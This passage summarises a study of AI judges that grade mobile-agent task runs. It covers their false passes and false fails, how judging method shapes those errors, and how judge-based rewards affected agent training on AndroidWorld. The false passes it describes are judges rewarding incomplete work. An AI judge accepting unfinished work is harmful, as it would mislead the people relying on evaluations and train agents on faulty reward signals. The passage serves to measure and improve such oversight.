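Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. GPT-5 mini had 48 of these, of which 30 were false fails and 18 were false passes. Qwen2.5-VL had 78, of which 71 were false passes and 7 were false fails. GPT-5 mini most often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen tended to accept incomplete work or overlook a condition, such as a requirement to find the nearest car park.

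These tendencies depend on the judging method as well as the model. GPT-5 mini wrongly failed 36% of the good runs with A3's sub-goal method, but fewer than 5% with SPA-Bench's method, which shows it every screenshot. A judge's error rates therefore have to be measured for the exact combination of model, prompt and evidence.

The correction can't change how the agents rank if it uses the same s and f for every agent. It could still help considerably with SPA-Bench's method using Qwen, which overstates success by a lot but ranks the agents mostly correctly. With AndroidArena's method using Claude, the ranking is unreliable, much as it was for some agents in AgentRewardBench, and fixing it would require separate labelled runs for each agent.

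#### Using the judges for training

The researchers also used judges to train an agent on AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks. The benchmark's built-in rules agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time, more than any of the three judges used for training. The agent trained with the rules succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 45.4% for the agent trained with GPT-5 mini, the best of the judges. The same rules graded the final results, which gave the agent trained on them an advantage.

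The judges GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate at 88.8%, but Qwen made more false passes. At its best point in training, the agent that learned from GPT-5.2 scored 42.6% on the easier tasks, and the one that learned from Qwen scored 39.9%. This fits the idea that false passes do more harm in training than false fails, but the evidence is weak because the two agents were tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks by the end of training.
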